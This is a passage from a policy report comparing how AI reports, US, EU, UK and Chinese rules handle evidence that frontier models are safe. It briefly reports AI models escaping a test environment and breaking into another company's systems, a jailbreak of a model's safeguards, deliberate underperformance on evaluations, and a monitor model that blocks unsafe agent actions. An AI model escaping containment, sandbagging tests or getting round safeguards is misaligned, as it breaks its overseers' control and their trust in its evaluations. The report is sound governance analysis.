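| What more research might produce | "Sound and practically useful" ways to give assurances of safety | "Practical techniques" for assurances of safety-related properties |
| Most quotable phrase | "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" | "Not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems" |

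The 2026 International AI Safety Report repeats, almost word for word, the 2025 sentence that rules out strong assurance about frontier systems. It also calls the methods impractical, but this is no harsher than the 2025 judgement. The difference is in how much the report promises. It says these methods could support high-confidence assurances "if successful", and only for some AI systems, whereas it describes red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a system fail, as already "empirically effective".

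The new wording is more accurate in one way, because a proof about a program shows a specific property and not safety in general. But a limit on behaviour is less useful to a regulator than a limit on risk, the quantity named in the 2025 wording. Suppose a developer proves that a model reveals a certain laboratory method in at most one conversation in a million. To turn that into a probability of harm, the regulator needs to know how many conversations there are, who receives the method and what they can do with it.

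The 2026 edition also drops a section on metrology, the science of measurement. In 2025 contributors had complained that measurements of AI risk lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. They wanted quantitative methods designed for AI, because the insurance industry's methods work best for losses that can be priced and can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. They argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. This work would help any government that wanted to enforce a numerical limit, with or without proofs.

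The overview of the 2026 Consensus's chapter on development still promises methods for building systems that are "guaranteed to meet their specifications", but the detailed part on design no longer covers any. It is unclear whether this change was meant to downgrade guarantees or mainly to save space, though a deliberate rejection would probably have removed the line in the overview too.

A policymakers' guide near the front is better evidence of priorities. It lists the research that experts consider most urgent in seven areas, including cyber misuse, biological security and loss of control, with references to the relevant sections. None of these references is to the section on quantitative verification.

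### What the 2026 edition covers instead

The largest addition is societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. It was part of the chapter on control in 2025 and now has its own chapter, with material on monitoring how AI spreads, responding to incidents and identifying AI agents online. New sections also cover agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving each one only the access it needs.

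The writers attribute the emphasis on resilience to a growing number of incidents. They report that AI-generated abuse images and cyberattacks have increased sharply, and that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models also fail often. Participants in one competition found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems.

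Open-weight models are a particular problem for guarantees. A proof about a neural network applies only to that network, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it into a different one. A law could stop a developer from releasing a model without a proof, but it could not make the proof apply to versions that users modify afterwards. ARIA turned towards resilience for much the same reason.

The research in the new sections produces a different kind of evidence. In one experiment cited by the 2026 Consensus, researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model then resisted later attempts to teach it the dangerous material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. A developer can use this result to choose the better safeguard, but it does not establish an upper limit on the probability that a determined attacker with more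 computing power will succeed.

Guarantees reappear in the chapter on control, which discusses using AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own to check those that do. Its example is Bengio's "Scientist AI". Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action breaks any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high. Suppose someone tells an agent to free up disk space without deleting anything important. Old backups are important on at least one plausible reading of that instruction, so the checker would stop the agent from deleting them. A checker that considers every plausible reading may also block a lot of useful work.

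According to the passage, which cites a 2025 paper by Bengio and others, certain approaches "could guarantee" that the checker identifies unsafe actions, within calculated limits on its error. The idea resembles ARIA's abandoned gatekeeper, and the claim is more hopeful than anything in the edition's section on verification. The guarantee is a possibility for future systems, but the policymakers' guide includes this research among its priorities for preventing loss of control.

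### The same people

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and helped steer both editions of the Consensus. Bengio also chairs the Report, and Russell was a senior adviser on its 2026 edition. This helps explain why both documents cover provable safety, although few developers work on it, and why their discussions of it rely on that paper. Both editions of the Consensus also reproduce Anthony Aguirre's diagram of artificial general intelligence from *Keep the Future Human*, but not the legal requirements he attached to it.

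The overlap cannot explain why the Consensus gave less space to guarantees in 2026, because all three men were still on the committee. The number of the paper's authors among the contributors also stayed at four, including Dalrymple in 2025 and Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore in 2026. Đorđe Žikelić, whose certificates put a limit on a controller's risk of failure, contributed to both editions.

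A change in writers may have mattered more. Tegmark was a writing coordinator in 2025 but not in 2026. However, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on the text in both years, and Ima Bello, Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, joined the coordinators for the second edition. Neither edition records who proposed which cuts.

These cautious assessments are more credible because supporters of guaranteed safe AI put their names to them, and those supporters had no obvious reason to understate what their own approach can do. But the Report and the Consensus should not count as two independent findings. The Consensus takes much of its material from the Report, and the Report cites the Consensus. Casper also belonged to the Report's writing group in 2026, and Mindermann was its scientific adviser.

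Bengio speaks more freely outside the Report. He also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his statement in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". He urged the Council's members to act now, which the Report's rules would not have let him do as its chair.

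## Standards of evidence in American bills and laws

No American law requires the developer of a frontier AI system to prove that it is safe, or to keep the probability of harm below a stated number. The closest attempt was an early version of California's 2024 bill SB 1047. The state laws that followed mainly require developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents. In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless forced a company to withdraw two models, without publishing any standard that the models had failed to meet.

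### SB 1047 and the "positive safety determination"

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or expected to perform as well as such models. Under the bill's first test, as described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to create a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training.

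The determination exempted a developer from the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to take precautions such as keeping the ability to shut it down. The bill's first version required every developer of a covered model to decide, before training began, whether it could make the determination. By April 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed developers to do this but no longer required it.

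Critics said the bill required developers to prove a negative, because they would have to rule out every prompt, every added tool and every later modification for a model that did not yet exist. The bill offered an easier route for models that would perform no better than one already known to lack hazardous capabilities, so mainly the most capable models would have needed a new argument. For those models, the critics had a point. Tests cannot prove that a hazardous capability is absent, and it was unclear how much the word "reasonably" relaxed the requirement.

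### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Later in the spring, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

In law and accounting, reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. Auditors give it when they report that a company's accounts contain no material errors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must have it before letting a reactor operate. Both fields have detailed standards for how much evidence is enough. AI developers had no such standards, so nobody could say in advance what would satisfy the bill.

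In the summer, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption and requiring third-party audits from 2028. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* mentions reports that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

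Negligence law ordinarily requires reasonable care, which means taking the precautions that a sensible person would take in the same position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. It would prevent $5 million of expected damage, so a careful developer would adopt it. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

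Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and for AI they would rarely have a reliable probability to put into it. But it shows how much the bill changed when reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance requires the developer to be confident that the harm will not happen, while reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. A company that took every sensible precaution and still had serious doubts about its model could meet the reasonable care standard but could not give reasonable assurance.

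The change also affected the burden of proof. The plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to show that the defendant was careless, so California's attorney general would have had to show what a developer did wrong. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

The final text that the California Legislature considered kept one limit on risk, which barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for this risk, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it was unreasonable. According to Inside Global Tech, developers would also have sent the attorney general yearly statements assessing the potential harms and whether their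 precautions were sufficient.

Supporters thought opponents were still attacking a demand for certainty that the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the required level of confidence among several provisions that opponents had misstated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". This is a good answer to critics of the final bill, but it does not show that they had misread the first version.

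Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner report that his stated concern was which models the bill covered. The veto therefore did not settle whether California would accept a law that made release depend on the level of risk.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

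SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It does not limit how likely a catastrophe may be. Davis Polk explain that developers must describe their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company whose framework tolerated a 5% chance of catastrophe each year could therefore comply with the law if it published the framework and kept to it.

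The law's closest provision to an evidence requirement is its ban on false or misleading statements. A developer that claims its model poses little risk may have to defend the claim in court. However, the legislature weakened this ban before passing the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a new exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

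New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little guidance. The legislature could have specified the risk more precisely, but it removed the prohibition instead.

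Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law. Developers have to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped earlier drafts' requirement for third-party audits. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the department can make rules under it.

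California has since moved towards using outside assessors. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Newsom signed two further bills in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

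### Federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, is the federal proposal that looks most like a licence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the energy secretary needed, including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). Anyone who deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

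The bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) sets no safety criteria for release, although the article reports that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". A developer could release a model that failed every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing and supplied the required material. The bill does not contain the words "proof", "guarantee" or "formal verification", and its only numbers concern computing power, fines and deadlines.

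The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Such data could in principle support a numerical limit later, but the bill defines an incident too broadly for that. The definition includes any "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100, so every model would have an incident rate near 100% and the figure would not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

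The energy secretary would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including certification and licensing. The bill is therefore best understood as a way to gather evidence for a future standard. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026.

Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives would give developers and the government different roles. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, followed the disclosure in July 2026 that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging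 Face, an AI platform company. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The government would have to identify the danger, and developers would not have to provide any evidence before release.

In September 2026, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill that returned to the idea of reasonable care. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and the federal courts would have a role. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that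 the draft would override state AI laws.

According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could "request proof" that developers were taking reasonable steps. "Proof" here has its everyday meaning, so a company could presumably answer with test results and records of its safeguards. These would be evidence of the company's conduct but would not demonstrate that the model is safe. Still, if the secretary could ask for this evidence at any time, he or she would have more power than SB 1047's final version gave California's attorney general, who could seek penalties only after harm or an imminent risk.

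Campaigners have not asked Congress for proof either. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter, again asking lawmakers for much less than it calls for in its own policy papers.

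### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

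The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also does not specify what a developer should show during the 30 days, or what happens if officials find a danger. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing viruses.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is nevertheless the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need. That is true for setting the threshold at which models deserve scrutiny. But a benchmark of hacking ability measures how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, and a regulator would need a separate standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

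Outsiders cannot tell whether the administration has such a standard. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document or its testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Around the start of November, officials declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and could help attackers. The government could still publish the level of risk it accepts and the kinds of evidence it considers.

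### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. It told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, and that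 other public models could find the same minor flaws.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government has not published its evidence. If the account is right, officials applied a stricter standard than any of the bills set, because one narrow failure outweighed all the tests. Only a proof that no jailbreak exists could meet that standard, and nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model. Anthropic similarly said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

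The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. It also treated access to a chatbot as an export, although users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged this reading.

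The government relaxed the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 26 June that officials had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for selected organisations to use Mythos. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

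These are promises about conduct, and the public cannot tell what evidence persuaded officials that the risk had become acceptable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that Commerce could have explained what threat it saw and what steps would remove it. Other developers would then have known what to prepare, as an aircraft manufacturer knows the failure rate it has to meet.

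OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if it rests on a clear process and technical facts.

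The table compares what each instrument demands:

| Instrument | Status | What the developer must show | Standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version | Replaced during 2024 | No hazardous capability, in order to escape other duties | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | The developer, which certifies it to the state |
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Replaced in August 2024 | The same | "Reasonable assurance" | The developer, which certifies it to the state |
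| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | Suitable precautions and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care"; no number | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues |
| SB 53 | In force | A published framework, release reports and incident reports | The developer's own thresholds | The attorney general and courts, on compliance and honesty |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Amended before taking effect | A safety protocol and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Unreasonable risk"; no number | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues |
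| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published framework, release reports and incident reports | The developer's own thresholds | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | In committee as of June 2026 | Participation in tests and any material requested | No pass mark | The energy secretary, on participation |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in 2026 | Independent audits and transparency reports | No numerical limit reported | Independent auditors |
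| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Nothing before release | The government may act if a system could cause catastrophic harm | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | Duty of care | The commerce secretary, with federal courts involved in blocking a release |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing; access is voluntary | A classified threshold of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency, on which models are covered |
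| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed and withdrawn in June 2026 | "Appropriate safeguards", after the withdrawal | Unpublished | The commerce secretary |

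## Standards of evidence in European, British and Chinese rules

The European Union, Britain and China do not require a formal proof that an AI system is safe. European law goes further than the American state laws. A company that releases one of the most capable AI models in the European Union must assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. If it follows the official code of practice, it must also explain to a regulator why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, although it chooses the acceptable level itself. Britain has no comparable law. China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots' answers to test questions, but not for the probability of a catastrophe.

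### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of electricity and water supplies, so the high-risk rules would probably cover an AI system that controls a power grid.

The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design and make human oversight possible. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

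The Act does not set those thresholds. One provider could allow its grid controller one dangerous frequency swing in ten years, and another could allow one in a thousand years. Either could rely on test results instead of a derived bound. A certificate like the one for the grid controller could be part of the evidence, but the Act does not require one.

For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance. Independent assessors check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

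### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

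*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a detailed procedure. The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show compliance in another way. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the computing threshold within a few years.

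### From a test score to a decision

A company that signs the Code must always consider four risks: help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do.

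Suppose a company has three tiers for cyberattacks, based on the share of steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a company network:

| Tier | Steps completed | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 30% | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 30% to 60% | Monitoring of all users |
| 3 | Over 60% | Access for vetted users only |

A new model completes 50%. The Code requires a safety margin, because testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model may improve after the test, and attackers may get round the safeguards. If the company adds a margin of 5 percentage points, it treats the score as 55% and the model stays in Tier 2, but a margin of 15 points moves the model to Tier 3. The Code specifies only that the margin must be "appropriate", so the company's choice can decide who gets access.

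The company may release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

### Words or numbers

Under the Code, a company's risk estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The company can rate a risk as "moderate", describe it as unlikely but high-impact, or give ranges for its probability and the damage in euros.

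One company might call a 1% risk unlikely and another might use the same word for 20%. Numerical ranges are easier to compare, but they can be too wide to be useful. A 1% to 5% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage means an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million.

Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantitative tiers, which make clear how a dangerous capability relates to the harm it could cause. They recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative tiers do not work. With quantitative tiers, the company in the cyberattack example would have to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with a model that completes 60% of the steps than with one that completes 30%. The Code requires the company to model how the harm could happen and to explain why its tiers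 keep the risk acceptable, but does not require it to give a probability for either.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because a company needs to have its framework approved internally only two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and could still relax its limits by revising the framework later. It would have to record what it changed and why, and give the regulator the new version within five business days.

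### Evidence in the Model Report

The company submits its evidence in a Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This is close to a safety case, although the Code does not use the term.

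The Code sets demanding standards for testing. Testers must try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming, and must be at least as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario. The results must also be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and one way to show this is to document how the test differs from real use. These requirements address known weaknesses of testing, but meeting them cannot establish an upper limit on the probability that a model is hiding an ability.

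The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can help the AI Office understand how a test works, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a fault affected one output in ten, five random samples would include no faulty output 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

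The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must introduce no materially different scenario for harm. The older model can qualify as a "safe reference model" without having gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception avoids repeating work for minor models, but it treats the absence of known problems as evidence of safety, which *Affirmative safety* argued regulators should not do.

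### Guarantees in the drafts and the final Code

The Code mentions safety guarantees once, in a list of eight example safety measures that includes techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. The summary of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses the same phrase. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, chaired one of the three working groups behind the safety chapter, which probably explains the wording.

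The phrase already appears in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in a list that the drafters added after some respondents asked for more detail about safety measures. They explained that few established solutions existed and that a fixed set of required measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. The relevant parts of the second draft and the final Code do not mention formal verification or safety cases by name. Other changes between the two matter more to a regulator:

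| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative guarantees | A measure companies "are encouraged to consider" | An example of a safety measure |
| Risk tiers | On a "fixed and comparable scale" for all companies, where possible | Measurable, but each company sets its own |
| Unacceptable risk | At least one tier for each risk | Each company describes and justifies its own criteria |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |
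| Argument for release | A "clear chain of reasoning" from evidence to safety claims | A "detailed justification" that the risks are acceptable |

The most important change is the loss of the common scale, which would have let the AI Office see that one company tolerated ten times as much risk as another. Two companies can now describe the same danger using different tests and tiers. Some of the other changes may reflect editing more than policy. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the third draft, which came between the two versions, as more streamlined than its predecessors.

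Listing a guarantee as a safety measure also confuses something that reduces risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, with a proof that the filter blocks them, which shows how small the risk is. A company with such a proof could also use it when estimating risk, but the Code gives it no special status in that estimate.

### Who judges, and from when

The company is the first to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. It normally has to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company first supplies an interim version. The company therefore does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Under the Act, however, the Commission can demand information, test a model, impose fines and order a company to withdraw the model. The Commission could therefore reject a company's argument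 that a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable, which California cannot do under SB 53.

This power is useful only if the AI Office has people who can find flaws in a long technical argument. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommended hiring methods like those of Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

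The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The high-risk rules were due to begin that same day, but the EU postponed most of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products as safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

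Loyens & Loeff explain that the delay is meant to leave time for technical standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### Technical standards that admit proofs

At least one international standard for AI already covers formal proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2023), gives engineers guidance on selecting, applying and managing formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, which usually means that small changes in the input do not change the result in a way that matters.

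A single artificial neuron can illustrate how such a proof works. Suppose a camera system recognises a stop sign when the score 2x − y is above 1, where x and y are measurements from the image. For one image, x is 1.0 and y is 0.5, so the score is 1.5. If glare can change each measurement by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. This is still above 1, so glare within those limits cannot make the system miss the sign in this image.

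Software can calculate such ranges for each layer of a network in turn, but they tend to widen along the way, so the method may fail to prove that a large network is robust even if it is. A successful proof also shows only that the answer is stable, which can be true even if the system mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign.

Neither the AI Act nor the Code makes this standard compulsory. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but providers may show compliance in other ways. A European standard that accepted proofs would probably work like the aviation supplement on formal methods, which lets manufacturers offer a proof for some objectives but doesn't require one.

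### Britain's missing bill

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to announce that it would seek suitable legislation. It has not introduced a bill, so nobody knows what evidence of safety a law would require.

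In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and that the government is seeking a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. There is a case for this order, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law would reach them mainly through sales in Britain. The EU, however, set conditions for its own market without waiting for international agreement. For now, the AI Security Institute needs developers' consent to test their models.

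The Conservative peer Chris Holmes reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority, require businesses to test their AI thoroughly and openly, and let accredited auditors inspect companies that train AI. The bill sets no numerical limit on risk and would not require businesses to demonstrate that their AI is safe before releasing it.

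More than 100 parliamentarians have backed a campaign by the non-profit ControlAI for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The campaign's statement warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but does not specify what developers should have to prove.

### China's pass marks

China checks many AI services before or around their public launch. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers most public chatbots. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

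Unlike the EU's Code, the Chinese rules come with numbers. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document for these assessments, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets out these tests:

- **Acceptable answers:** the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
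- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- **Excessive refusals:** it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

These limits apply to test scores and are fairly loose. A chatbot that only just passed the first test could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions. If it received a million similar questions a day, it would answer about 100,000 of them unacceptably. The test also counts all failures equally, so a rude answer lowers the score as much as instructions for a weapon.

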